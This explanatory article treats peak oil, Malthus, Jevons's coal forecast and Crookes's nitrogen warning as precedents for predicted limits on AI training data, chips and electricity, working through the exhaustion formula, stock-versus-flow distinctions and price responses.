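# Peak oil and other resource-exhaustion forecasts as precedents for predicted limits on AI data, chips and power

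## How exhaustion forecasts work and why they are compared with AI

A resource-exhaustion forecast is a prediction that people will run short of something their economy depends on. Forecasters have made such predictions about food since 1798, and later about coal, nitrogen fertiliser, metals and oil. The most famous is peak oil, the claim that world oil output is near its maximum and will then decline for good. Since 2022, researchers have made similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train AI models on very large collections of text, using specialised chips that run for weeks or months and use a lot of electricity. Much of the improvement in the models has come from using more text, chips and electricity. Some forecasters argue that if any one of these runs short, AI will reach an input wall, a point at which it stops improving through scale.

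People on both sides of the argument over AI's limits cite oil. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data" and compared text with fossil fuel, as Maginative reported in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*. Ferguson and Levin (2024) answered in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* that new extraction methods had proved generations of peak oil predictions wrong. The value of either comparison depends on what the old forecasters calculated, why they were right or wrong, and how closely text, chips and electricity resemble resources extracted from the ground.

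### The formula

Most exhaustion forecasts start from three numbers: an estimated stock, the present rate of use, and the rate at which use is growing. A stock is the total amount of something that exists or that people can use, such as the barrels of oil in the ground. The simplest calculation ignores growth and divides the stock by a year's use, so that 600 tons last 60 years if people use 10 tons a year. Once use grows, the time to exhaustion becomes

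T = (1/g) ln(1 + gS/P)

where T is the number of years until the stock is gone, S is the stock, P is the amount people use per year at present, and g is the yearly growth in use, written as a fraction (0.07 for 7 percent). The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, the power of e (about 2.718) that gives the number in the brackets.

The physicist Albert Bartlett explained the derivation for a wide audience in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978). If use grows at a steady rate g, people will be using P × e^(gt) a year t years from now. Total use between now and year T is (P/g) × (e^(gT) − 1). Setting that total equal to S and solving for T gives the formula.

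For the stock that lasts 60 years at present use, S/P is 60. If use grows 7 percent a year, gS/P is 4.2, the logarithm of 5.2 is about 1.65, and dividing by 0.07 gives about 24 years. If the stock is actually five times as large as the forecaster thought, it would last 300 years at present use but about 44 years with 7 percent growth.

Even a large addition to the stock delays exhaustion only briefly when use keeps doubling. As a rule of thumb, the doubling time in years is 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so use that grows 7 percent a year doubles every ten years. Measured at today's rate of use, people consume about 14 years' worth of the stock in the first decade, 29 in the second and 59 in the third, with each decade using more than all the earlier ones combined.

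AI has grown much faster than 7 percent a year. The International Energy Agency, which tracks data-centre construction by satellite, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months. The table applies the formula to four growth rates, ending with this one.

| Growth in use | Years until exhaustion, if the stock is 60 times present yearly use | Years until exhaustion, if the stock is 300 times present yearly use |
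|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 300 |
| 2 percent a year | 39 | 97 |
| 7 percent a year | 24 | 44 |
| Tripling every 18 months | 5 | 7 |

Further down the table, the exhaustion date depends more on the growth rate and less on the size of the stock. In the last row, a fivefold error in the stock moves the date by about two years. This is the best argument that forecasters of exhaustion have, because when use grows fast, even a very generous estimate of what is left delays the date only briefly. It is also their weak point, because the whole result then depends on g, and few things triple every 18 months for long. If use instead shrank by 2 percent a year, the 60-year stock would never run out, because all future use would add up to only 50 years' worth at today's rate.

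Bartlett acknowledged that the formula assumes use grows at a constant rate until the last unit is gone, then drops abruptly to zero. No real industry behaves like that. He argued that governments and businesses say they want steady growth, so it is fair to ask how long a resource could support it. The formula works well for testing whether a given rate of growth can continue. It is much less good at predicting when a resource will run out, which is how people have mostly used it.

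### Stocks and flows

A flow is an amount supplied or used per unit of time, such as barrels a day or chips a year. The difference matters because the formula describes a stock that people draw down, and two of AI's three inputs, chips and electricity, are flows. Factories make a certain number of chips each year, and buyers queue when they want more. In June 2026, C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced chips, told reporters that customers wanted more than the company could supply and that it was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Such a shortage can be severe, but a new factory ends it. Some of the fuels used to generate electricity are stocks, although electricity itself is a flow.

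Text is closer to a stock, but its size depends heavily on what the forecaster counts, including which languages. Stan (2026) noted in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content. A developer who needs Chinese text therefore has a far smaller stock than one who can use English.

AI researchers count text in tokens, the fragments that software splits it into before training. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words. The needs for text, chips and electricity are linked by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Chips carry out these operations, and electricity powers the chips. The amount of compute also depends on the amount of text and the number of parameters, which are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. Each token takes about 6 operations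 per parameter, and a widely used recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. With that recipe, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text.

Those figures come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), the best-known forecast of an AI data shortage. It has the usual three ingredients, but it replaces cumulative use with the size of the largest single training set, because training on a text doesn't use it up. The forecast shortage arrives when that training set would be as big as the whole stock of public human-written text. The 2024 revision put the largest training sets at about 10 trillion tokens, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the effective stock, after allowing for poor quality and repeated use, at about 400 trillion. At that rate, the largest training set would exceed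 the stock in a little over four years. The full model, which also allows for limits on compute, gives a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032.

### Resources, reserves and three ways to run short

Forecasts for minerals often use the wrong number for S in the formula. Geologists distinguish a resource, which is all of a material thought to exist in a form that someone might one day extract, from reserves, which are the part that companies have located and could extract profitably at today's prices with today's methods. The US Geological Survey's annual mineral summaries (USGS, 2026) describe reserves as a "working inventory". A mining company has little reason to pay for drilling to prove ore it will not mine for fifty years.

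In 1970, world copper reserves were about 280 million tons, while geologists put total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 1.6 billion. Miners have since produced about 712 million tons, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million, an increase that geologists call reserve growth. Even the resource estimate now looks too low, because the copper mined since 1970 and the 2024 reserves already add up to about 1.7 billion tons.

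"Running out" is just as loose a term. Strictly, it means physical exhaustion, which is rare for minerals because extraction usually becomes too expensive long before the last ton. It can also mean a production peak, when yearly output reaches a maximum and then falls, possibly with much of the stock still in the ground. Output can peak because buyers have switched to something they like better, so a peak isn't always a sign of scarcity. A third meaning is a rise in cost, when producers have worked the best deposits and each further ton takes more labour, energy or money. Someone who predicted that a metal would be gone by a certain year may have been wrong about exhaustion but right that the metal would become expensive. Judging an old forecast therefore requires first establishing which of these events the forecaster meant.

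### What happens when the price rises

The formula leaves out price, and most of the case against exhaustion forecasts rests on that omission. When a material becomes scarce, its price tends to rise, which changes how much people produce and buy. Economists measure these responses by the price elasticities of supply and demand, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded for each 1 percent change in price.

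Suppose buyers want 100 units of a metal a year at the current price and producers can supply only 90. In the first months neither side can do much. A 10 percent price rise increases supply by one unit and reduces demand by one, an elasticity of about 0.1 on each side, so the price has to rise by 50 percent before supply and demand meet at 95 units. Some years later, producers have opened new mines and manufacturers have redesigned their products. A 10 percent rise now increases supply by five units and reduces demand by five, which is enough to close the same gap. The metal was no scarcer underground in the first case than in the second. A sharp price jump is therefore much better evidence of how quickly people can adjust than of how much of the material is left.

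Those numbers reflect several kinds of adjustment. Companies explore for new deposits or work poorer grades of ore that were not worth mining at the old price, which makes S larger. Users use less and get more out of each unit, and manufacturers replace the scarce input with another material, method or design that does the same job. Both changes reduce P or slow g. Scrap dealers recycle part of what people have already used, and engineers develop methods that make extraction cheaper or the material less necessary. The formula cannot represent these adjustments because it holds S and g fixed.

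AI developers have counterparts to most of these. Villalobos and colleagues discuss several, including non-public text such as private messages, repeated training on the same pages, techniques for learning more from each token, and synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. They thought private messages were a poor prospect, for legal and privacy reasons as much as for quality, and synthetic data was one of the most promising options. Although their paper is known for its exhaustion date, on balance they expected developers to get past the shortage. Throughout this subject, a forecast that a stock will be fully used is a separate claim from a forecast that whatever depends on it will stop growing.

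### Response lag

None of these responses is immediate. The response lag is the time between a rise in price and the arrival of the new supply or substitute it prompts. For AI's electricity supply, Kirsten Horton, who worked for eight years in the British government's energy department, reports waits of more than five years for large gas turbines and five years or more for high-voltage transformers, which any large power network needs (*AI is going to run out of power*, 2026). Solar panels and batteries arrive much sooner, but a very large site that runs on them still needs the transformers. Horton also cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts of power in 2025 to 50 by 2030. On those figures, their demand would grow tenfold before a transformer ordered in 2025 arrived.

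Even with such a queue, manufacturers are cautious about building factories because they doubt that the high price will last, and this causes part of the lag. American companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then the expected demand failed to appear. By 2005 ABB, one of the largest makers of transformers, was closing plants and cutting a tenth of the jobs in that business. Horton thinks the industry is right to fear a repeat.

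Oil producers share that fear. In Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025), the commodities strategist Jeff Currie argues that technology companies now produce a physical commodity, computing by the hour, and could face a collapse like the one that hit shale oil a decade earlier. A long lag makes both errors more likely, because supply arrives too late to relieve the shortage and then a great deal of it can arrive at once.

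Spending more money does not shorten every lag. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) describes several delays, including one in New Mexico, where state regulators blocked a gas pipeline that was to serve a data-centre project of the software company Oracle. The article also quotes the columnist Chris Bryant, who points out that AI's inputs are useful only in combination. A company that has bought its chips but cannot finish its data centre has chips it cannot use, even though it is short of computing capacity.

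Three questions follow for any exhaustion forecast, whether its subject is coal or text.

1. Was the stock estimate right? A forecaster who mistakes reserves for the whole resource starts with too small a number, though estimates can err in the other direction too.

2. Did prices signal scarcity? The responses depend on someone noticing a higher price. If nobody owns the resource, or a government holds the price down, people may take the last of it while it is still cheap.

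3. Did the response arrive in time? A substitute that needs ten years of construction is little help in a shortage that is five years away.

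## Malthus on food and Jevons on British coal

In 1798 Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet expected human society to keep improving, and Malthus replied that the food supply would not allow it. He argued that population, when nothing checks it, grows geometrically, doubling at equal intervals, while food grows only arithmetically, by the same amount in each interval.

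Malthus took his population doubling time of 25 years from the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young. For Britain, he started with 7 million people and just enough food for them. He assumed that farmers could add enough food for another 7 million every 25 years, though he thought this was more than they could manage.

| Years from the start | Population if unchecked (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
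|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus calculated that if nothing checked population growth, Britain would have 77 million people with nothing to eat after a century. He wanted to show that something must constantly hold population down, and did not expect Britain ever to have these extra people. He described two kinds of check. Some people delay marriage because they cannot afford a family. Where that is not enough, hunger and disease reduce the population by killing people, especially children.

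Part of Malthus's argument is arithmetic. A population that keeps doubling will eventually overtake a food supply that grows by fixed amounts, whatever the starting figures. But the arithmetic does not show when this will happen, or that food does grow by fixed amounts. Malthus had American population figures to support his claim about population, but no comparable record of harvests to support his claim about food. His forecast depends on a further claim, that extra food soon leads to extra people, so the poor can never be better off for long.

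Malthus's forecast failed. The world had about 1 billion people in 1800 and has more than 8 billion now, and on average they eat better. The global food supply has risen from about 2,200 calories per person a day in the early 1960s to nearly 3,000. Great Britain's population grew from 10.5 million to 37 million over the nineteenth century, and diets had improved by the end. Farmers raised their yields, and after Parliament repealed the Corn Laws (the duties on imported grain) in 1846, a growing share of the food came from overseas. From the 1870s, British couples began to have fewer children even though they were richer, the reverse of what Malthus's argument implies.

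Economic historians judge Malthus more favorably on the centuries before 1798. After plague killed between a third and a half of the English population in the fourteenth century, real wages rose, then fell back as the population recovered. Gregory Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the average person in 1800 lived no better than the average person of the Stone Age, because population growth had absorbed every gain in output. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011) also found that, up to the year 1500, countries with better land or earlier farming had more people per square mile but were not noticeably richer. If they are right, Malthus described well how economies had worked for thousands of years, but Britain's was ceasing to work that way when he wrote.

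### Jevons's calculation

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons applied Malthus's principle to coal, the fuel of British industry. Britain could by then buy its food abroad with goods made in steam-driven factories, so he thought the limit on its growth had moved from corn to coal. He considered this a worse position because a well-kept farm yields crops forever, while a mine's output must eventually decline after it peaks.

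Jevons took his estimate of Britain's coal from the geologist Edward Hull, who put the available supply at 83,000 million tons down to a depth of 4,000 feet. A seam one foot thick holds about a million tons per square mile, so Hull multiplied thickness by area and then made deductions. The Newcastle field had ten workable seams, 36 feet thick in total, which would have held 16,560 million tons if they had all extended under its 460 square miles. Hull counted 8,548 million because erosion had stripped away much of the upper seams, and he allowed a further third for waste. Jevons admitted that he did not know how Hull had calculated the correction for erosion, which removed almost half the coal.

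Jevons had only ten years of reliable data from which to estimate the growth rate, because the Mining Record Office had begun collecting output figures in 1854. Output had grown by an average of 3.26 percent a year up to 1863, or by 3.7 percent a year between the boom years of 1854 and 1861. He settled on a rate of 3.5 percent.

The assumed growth rate affected the forecasts far more than the assumed stock of coal. The engineer William Armstrong had already calculated that about 80,000 million tons would last 930 years at the current rate of use, or 212 years if output rose by 2.75 million tons every year. Jevons objected that industries grow by a percentage, not by a fixed amount. The exhaustion formula gives 102 years with his figures. He saw that a larger stock would help very little, and guessed that 50% more coal would postpone the end of growth by perhaps a generation, compared with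 11 years according to the formula.

Jevons's table started from Britain's coal output in 1861 and added 3.5 percent a year. The actual figures for 1871 to 1901 come from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Coal Production for United Kingdom*.

| Year | Jevons's table (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) | Actual as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 100% |
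| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 | 100% |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 | 93% |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 | 79% |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 | 66% |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 | 58% |

The table continues with 658.6 million tons in 1921, 929.0 million in 1931, 1,310.5 million in 1941 and 1,848.6 million in 1951. By 1961 Britain would use 2,607.5 million tons a year, 31 times as much as a century earlier. Total use over 110 years would be 102,704 million tons, more than all the coal in Hull's estimate.

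Two royal commissions read these figures as a forecast and faulted Jevons when output fell short of them. A. W. Flux, the economist who edited the 1906 edition of *The Coal Question*, objected that Jevons had called the calculation hypothetical and had used its absurd totals to show that growth of 3.5 percent could not last.

Jevons's actual predictions were looser. He expected growth to slow noticeably within a century and thought coal might become harmfully expensive within a lifetime. He also considered it moderate to suppose that, if growth stopped within fifty years, consumption would by then probably be three or four times its 1865 level. British output peaked 48 years later, in 1913, at 287 million tons, about three times the 95 million of 1865.

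Jevons was less successful in explaining what would slow the growth. He thought new uses for coal were practically unlimited and only rising costs would limit them. But Flux found that average growth had already dropped from 3.9 percent a year in the decade after 1855–64 to 2.6 percent in the next and 1.8 percent in the one after that, before recovering to 2.2 percent. Coal was not yet expensive. The best Newcastle coal had cost 9 shillings a ton on board ship in the 1860s, and British coal as a whole averaged just over 10 shillings in 1913. These prices are not strictly comparable, but the difference is far smaller than the doubling Jevons feared. Jevons had measured his growth rate in the middle of a boom. Flux thought growth slowed afterwards because railways, steamships and factories had been adopting steam for the first time in the 1850s and 1860s, which could happen only once.

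### Why he feared cost more than exhaustion

Jevons did not expect the coal to run out. In the preface to his second edition he called the mines "literally inexhaustible", because nobody would ever get to the bottom of them. He distinguished what miners could physically do from what would be profitable. He thought they could reach 5,000 feet if they had to. He also corrected Hull, who had overestimated the heat of deep mines by adding the warmth of the air to that of the rock.

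Deep coal is expensive to mine. A shaft costs more per foot the deeper it goes, and the owner pays interest for years before any coal comes up. At Monkwearmouth, on the north-east coast, miners began a shaft in 1826, struck water that poured in at 3,000 gallons a minute, and took twenty years to reach the seam that made the pit a success. Deep mines also need more workers. At the South Hetton colliery, only 140 of the 529 employees cut coal. The others moved it, sorted it, or kept the mine ventilated and in repair. Jevons estimated that if all Britain's coal came from an average depth of 2,000 feet, manufacturers would pay about twice as much for fuel.

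Jevons's argument depended on comparing Britain with other countries, because a doubled coal price would not have been fatal if every country had faced it. The most important comparison was with the United States, whose coalfields were about 37 times as extensive as Britain's and held much of their coal near the surface. He expected industry to move to wherever power was cheapest. He thought better engines would not save Britain, because foreigners could buy them too and because using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it in total. A higher price would make thinner seams worth working, but he pointed out that the higher price was the harm he predicted.

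### Petroleum, wind and imported coal

Jevons devoted a chapter to possible substitutes for coal. Wind was too irregular, and a single ironworks, at Dowlais in Wales, would have needed about 1,000 large windmills. Replacing coal with wood would have required forests two and a half times the area of the United Kingdom. Water power was reliable in a few places, but engineers had already brought the water wheel close to its maximum efficiency, while the steam engine could still improve threefold. He therefore expected technical progress to strengthen coal's position.

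Jevons agreed that petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but he believed it was a product of coal and that natural supplies were much smaller and less certain. He thought anyone who wanted more would have to distil it from coal at great expense. Petroleum cost about 15 pounds a ton, more than thirty times the price of coal at Newcastle. He concluded that using more of it would only deplete the coal mines faster.

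This was a reasonable reading of the evidence six years after the first American oil boom began, but it was wrong. Jevons took the supply and price of a very young industry as a guide to what it could ever produce. He allowed for an unforeseen discovery, and even thought it just possible that people would one day collect the sun's energy. This did not reassure him, because he thought a new source of power would probably favour other countries.

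Jevons rejected even more firmly the idea that Britain might import coal, calling it a "commercial impossibility and absurdity". Coal was so bulky that bringing the country's supply from America would take about 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day. Manufacturers who had to pay for that shipping could not compete with those beside the mine.

### The peak of 1913 and what followed

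Coal did become more costly to mine, as Jevons had expected, but the labour needed rose before the price did. According to Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011), employment in British coal mining grew from 315,000 in 1865 to 1.13 million in 1913, while output per hour of work fell from about 0.14 tons to 0.11. Miners were working deeper and thinner seams, largely by hand, and machines cut only 8.5 percent of British coal in 1913.

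More than a third of that year's output, about 98 million tons, left the country as exports or as fuel for ships, so the industry depended heavily on customers who could buy elsewhere. The industry lost miners and markets in the First World War, and by 1925 output was down to 243 million tons, according to Grace's Guide. Germany was sending free coal to France and Italy as war reparations, and its mines produced about 7 percent more coal per hour of work than British mines in 1925 and 24 percent more by 1935. In the last quarter of 1925, British owners mined 73 percent of their coal at a loss. Stoppages over pay and hours cut output by about 30 percent in 1921 and 50 percent in 1926. By 1938 coal exports had fallen to about 36 million tons, roughly half the 1913 figure.

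The effects of geology and management are hard to separate here. Thinner and deeper seams raised British costs, but Flux noted in 1906 that much of Germany's coal also lay deep. If German mines still pulled ahead, much of the difference must come from how quickly each country installed machinery. Resilience suggests that faster innovation would have delayed the British peak substantially.

British coal consumption kept rising for another four decades. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* dates the peak to 1956, at 221 million tonnes, about a twelfth of the figure for 1961 in Jevons's table. The government had nationalised the mines in 1947 and invested heavily in them, and output recovered for about ten years.

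Demand for British coal then fell as railways changed from steam to diesel and electricity, homes switched from coal fires and coal gas to natural gas from the North Sea, and Parliament restricted smoke after a London smog killed about 4,000 people in 1952. By 1970, cheap coal was also arriving from Russia and Poland (The Guardian, *Declining industry*, 2015). The year-long miners' strike of 1984–85 began over pit closures, and many more closures followed. Mining jobs fell from more than 700,000 in the 1950s to fewer than 50,000 by 1990.

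Power stations kept burning coal the longest. Coal generated 65 percent of British electricity in 1990 and 32 percent in 2000, after newly privatised companies built cheaper, cleaner gas-fired plants. A tax on carbon emissions from 2013, limits on air pollution, new wind and solar power, and falling demand for electricity eliminated most of the remaining coal generation. The last three large deep mines, Hatfield, Thoresby and Kellingley, closed in 2015, and the last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024. The few very small deep mines that remain produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), compared with 292 million tonnes (287 million long tons) in 1913.

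Trade figures allow a rough estimate of how much geology contributed to the decline. About 100 million tonnes of the lost output had gone to foreign buyers and ships, and roughly half of that trade disappeared before the Second World War. Costlier seams were a serious cause of the loss of this trade, along with slow mechanisation, strikes, reparations and the spread of oil-fired ships. The other 190 million tonnes or so had gone to users in Britain. Imported coal replaced about 50 million tonnes of this at its peak in 2006, and the rest was lost to other fuels, greater efficiency, and factories closing or moving abroad. Geology therefore contributed substantially to perhaps a third of the decline and much less to the rest. This may understate its role somewhat, since the high cost of British coal made every alternative more attractive. Falling demand caused at least the later stages of the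 decline, as it did in Pennsylvania's anthracite mines.

### Which of Jevons's claims held

Jevons was correct in his central claim that the growth of the 1850s and 1860s could not continue, and growth slowed sooner than his argument required. He was also right that British coal output would peak and then decline. Rising costs contributed to this, but less than he had predicted.

He was right about Britain's relative position too. In the 1860s the country produced more coal than the rest of the world, and the United States overtook it in 1899. Coal gave American industry much the same advantage it had once given British industry.

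Jevons expected this to do Britain much more harm than it did. Without cheap coal, he thought, the country could keep a moderate trade in skilled and artistic goods but would have to give up its lead in manufacturing and shipping, and many of its people would emigrate. Britain did lose its lead, but its population kept growing, and the average person there is now several times richer than in 1913. Jevons had treated the country's share of world industry and its standard of living as if they would rise and fall together.

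Jevons was wrong about substitutes for coal, except in warning that Britain might have no special advantage in whatever replaced it. Britain had none in the first half of the twentieth century, when the replacement was imported oil, and companies found gas and then oil under the North Sea only in the 1960s. He was also wrong about imports. Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019) shows that Britain has imported more coal than it has mined since 2001. Jevons thought this trade absurd, but it became practical partly because the country no longer needed coal for everything.

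Hull's estimate of the stock turned out to matter least. Electric Insights' *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power* (2024) estimates that Britain has dug up and burned some 25 billion tonnes of coal since 1850, less than a third of what Hull thought available. Officials now class only about 3.8 billion tonnes as economically recoverable. If Hull was roughly right, more than 50 billion tonnes of the coal he counted as available are still in the ground and nobody expects to mine them at a profit.

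## Crookes's nitrogen warning and the Haber–Bosch process

In his *Address of the President before the British Association* in September 1898, the chemist William Crookes told Britain's main scientific gathering that the world would soon run short of wheat. He recalled Jevons's warning about coal and called his own subject far more important. The Spectator compared the two men that same month, though it wrongly credited Jevons with predicting a worldwide coal famine. Unlike Jevons, Crookes thought a new technology could prevent the shortage, and he asked chemists to develop it.

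### Wheat, land and Chilean nitrate

Crookes counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", mostly people of European descent, up from 371 million in 1871. At 4.5 bushels a head, they needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year for food and seed. The last harvest had produced 1,921 million, and stocks from earlier years had hidden most of the gap. He gave little thought to other grains as substitutes because he believed wheat explained what he saw as the superiority of European peoples.

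He then surveyed the wheat-growing countries for new land. The United States, the largest exporter, had no suitable prairie left and would have to import wheat within a generation. Most of Siberia was too cold, and Canada's wheat area had grown much more slowly than promoters had expected. Argentina had too few farm workers and suffered from frosts and locusts. In all, he found room to add about 100 million acres to the existing 163 million. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, the new land would feed the growing population until 1931.

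After that, farmers would have to raise their yields, which for wheat meant adding nitrogen. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but wheat can take it up only in "fixed" form, in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate. At Rothamsted, an English experimental farm, John Lawes and Henry Gilbert had grown wheat on one field for thirteen years without manure and harvested 11.9 bushels an acre. Over the next thirteen years they added nitrate of soda and other minerals and harvested 36.4. Crookes worked out that each extra bushel took about 23 pounds of nitrate. To raise the world's yield to 20 bushels an acre, farmers would need 12 million tons of nitrate a year, and the world was then using 1.25 million.

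The only large source of nitrate was a desert in northern Chile. Cautious people there thought the good ore would last 20 to 30 years at just over a million tons a year. Crookes allowed generously for poorer ore and estimated 50 years at a million tons a year, which implies a stock of about 50 million tons. That stock would last no more than four years at the rate needed to feed the world.

Crookes had a recent example of depletion in guano, the dried seabird droppings that had been the leading nitrogen fertiliser of the mid-nineteenth century. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022), a history of the chemistry that solved Crookes's problem, reports that world guano imports reached 522,000 tons in 1871, then fell as the best Peruvian deposits ran out.

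Crookes proposed taking nitrogen from the air, which holds about seven tons of it above every square yard of ground. He had shown in 1892 that a strong electric discharge makes air burn, combining its nitrogen with its oxygen. From a later experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, he estimated that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 units (kilowatt-hours) of electricity. It would cost £26 with steam power but only £5 with water power at Niagara Falls, while Chilean nitrate sold for £7 10s.

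Crookes's own figures contradict his further claim that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons without losing much of its flow. At 14,000 units a ton, the factories would need about 19 million kilowatts running day and night, more than three times the power of the entire river between Lake Erie and Lake Ontario. He was right that fixing nitrogen was possible, but he greatly underestimated how hard it would be to supply the energy.

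### Why ammonia was hard to make

The nitrogen in air consists of pairs of atoms joined by a triple bond, one of the strongest in chemistry. This makes the gas almost inert, because the bond has to break before the atoms can combine with anything else. Nitrogen can combine with hydrogen to form ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction runs in both directions. As ammonia builds up, more of it breaks down, until it breaks down as fast as it forms and the proportion of ammonia stops changing. This balance, called equilibrium, sets the highest possible yield.

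Forming ammonia gives off heat, so a higher temperature shifts the balance towards breakdown and reduces the yield. But at low temperatures nitrogen's triple bond hardly ever breaks, and the reaction is too slow to be useful.

Pressure helps because four molecules of gas turn into two, which take up less space. At a given temperature, the ratio

p(NH₃)² / (p(N₂) × p(H₂)³)

has a fixed value at equilibrium, where each p is the part of the total pressure that comes from that gas. If an engineer compresses the mixture to ten times the pressure, the top of the fraction grows 100 times and the bottom 10,000 times. More ammonia must then form to restore the ratio. Fritz Haber, the German chemist who solved the problem, gave the yields in his Nobel lecture of 1920.

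| Temperature | Ammonia at equilibrium, normal pressure | Ammonia at equilibrium, 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| 200 °C | 15% | 86% |
| 400 °C | 0.4% | 36% |
| 500 °C | 0.1% | 18% |
| 600 °C | 0.05% | 8% |
| 1,000 °C | 0.004% | 0.9% |

A catalyst, a material that speeds up a reaction without being consumed, makes the middle rows usable. Nitrogen molecules attach to its surface and split, so the reaction goes quickly at about 500 °C. The catalyst cannot raise the yield, because it also speeds up the breakdown of ammonia.

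Most of the gas therefore leaves the catalyst unchanged. The operator cools the gas or washes it with water to remove the ammonia, then pumps the rest back over the catalyst with fresh nitrogen and hydrogen. After many passes, nearly all the gas has become ammonia. The hot outgoing gas also warms the incoming gas, which saves fuel.

### From a laboratory bench to Oppau

Chemists had tried to make ammonia from its elements for a century. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading physical chemist, thought he had succeeded and took the method to BASF, the German dye manufacturer. Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the company, found that Ostwald's ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron catalyst.

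Haber took up the problem in 1903 after a proposal from the Margulies brothers of the Austrian Chemical Works. In 1905 he reported only 0.012 percent ammonia at about 1,020 °C, which seemed to rule out an industrial process. In 1907 Walther Nernst, a rival whose theory predicted even less ammonia, publicly called Haber's numbers very inaccurate and suggested that he repeat the measurements under pressure. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol did so and found that the true figure was less than half the original one, but the work led them to conditions under which a factory might succeed. Johnson argues that this quarrel was essential to the breakthrough.

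BASF signed a contract with Haber in 1908, and on 2 July 1909 he and Le Rossignol delivered an apparatus that made ammonia continuously. It produced about 125 millilitres an hour, according to the online history *haberbosch process* (2018).

Two other methods were already in industrial use. In Norway, Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde used cheap water power to run electric arcs through air, much as Crookes had proposed. Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro passed nitrogen over hot calcium carbide to make calcium cyanamide, which can serve as a fertiliser or be turned into ammonia. In his *Award ceremony speech* for Haber's Nobel Prize, Ekstrand (1920) compared the cost of making nitrate fertiliser by each method. If the Norwegian method cost 100, Haber's cost 103 and the cyanamide method 117. Haber's method made ammonia much more cheaply than the others, and it did not depend on water power. It used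 about half a kilowatt-hour of electricity per kilogram of ammonia, though the coal that supplied its hydrogen contained far more energy.

BASF assigned Bosch to build a factory. Bosch (1932) recalled in *The development of the chemical high pressure method* that he needed cheap hydrogen, a practical catalyst and a reactor that could withstand the process. Hydrogen was the largest expense. His staff made it by passing steam over hot coke, which gives hydrogen and carbon monoxide. They later used a catalyst to make the carbon monoxide react with more steam, which produced more hydrogen.

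Haber's best catalyst was osmium, but the world's supply was a few kilograms, and BASF had bought it. Alwin Mittasch's laboratory ran about 20,000 tests, with 24 small reactors working day and night for years, and settled on iron with small amounts of alumina and alkali. This cheap material replaced osmium, which was much scarcer than Chilean nitrate.

The first two production reactors burst after 80 hours. Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, found that hot compressed hydrogen was seeping into the steel and removing the carbon that gave it strength. No affordable material would keep the hydrogen out, so he used two layers, a thin lining of soft steel to hold the gas in and a strong outer jacket to bear the pressure. Holes drilled through the jacket let the hydrogen that seeped through the lining escape before it could do damage.

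The plant opened in 1913 at Oppau, near BASF's main works. It reached 20 tonnes of ammonia a day in 1914, about ten thousand times the rate of Haber's apparatus five years earlier.

### War, Chile and the food supply

Ammonia can be turned into nitric acid, which is used to make explosives. Germany had been the largest buyer of Chilean nitrate before the First World War, and the British blockade cut off its supply. The government needed munitions, so it backed a huge expansion of ammonia production, including a second works at Leuna. Germany ended the war able to export nitrogen.

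Chile kept its trade at first. Ekstrand put consumption of its nitrate at 500,000 tons of nitrogen a year or more, or about 3 million tons of nitrate, which was more than twice the exports of 1898. But synthetic nitrogen kept getting cheaper, and the trade collapsed in the Depression of the early 1930s. As with British coal, customers left before the deposits ran out. Chile had by then exported more than the 50 million tons that Crookes had allowed for, and companies still mine nitrate there today.

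Synthetic fertiliser affected the food supply mostly after 1950, when farmers in many more countries began to use it heavily. Johnson reports estimates that 30 to 50 percent of the people now alive depend on it for their food. The range is wide because the share depends on what people eat and how much farmers could grow by other means. World demand for synthetic ammonia exceeds 100 million tons a year, according to Wikipedia's *History of the Haber process*. Making it uses 1 to 2 percent of the world's energy, and nitrogen that washes off fields damages rivers and coastal waters.

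### A backstop technology

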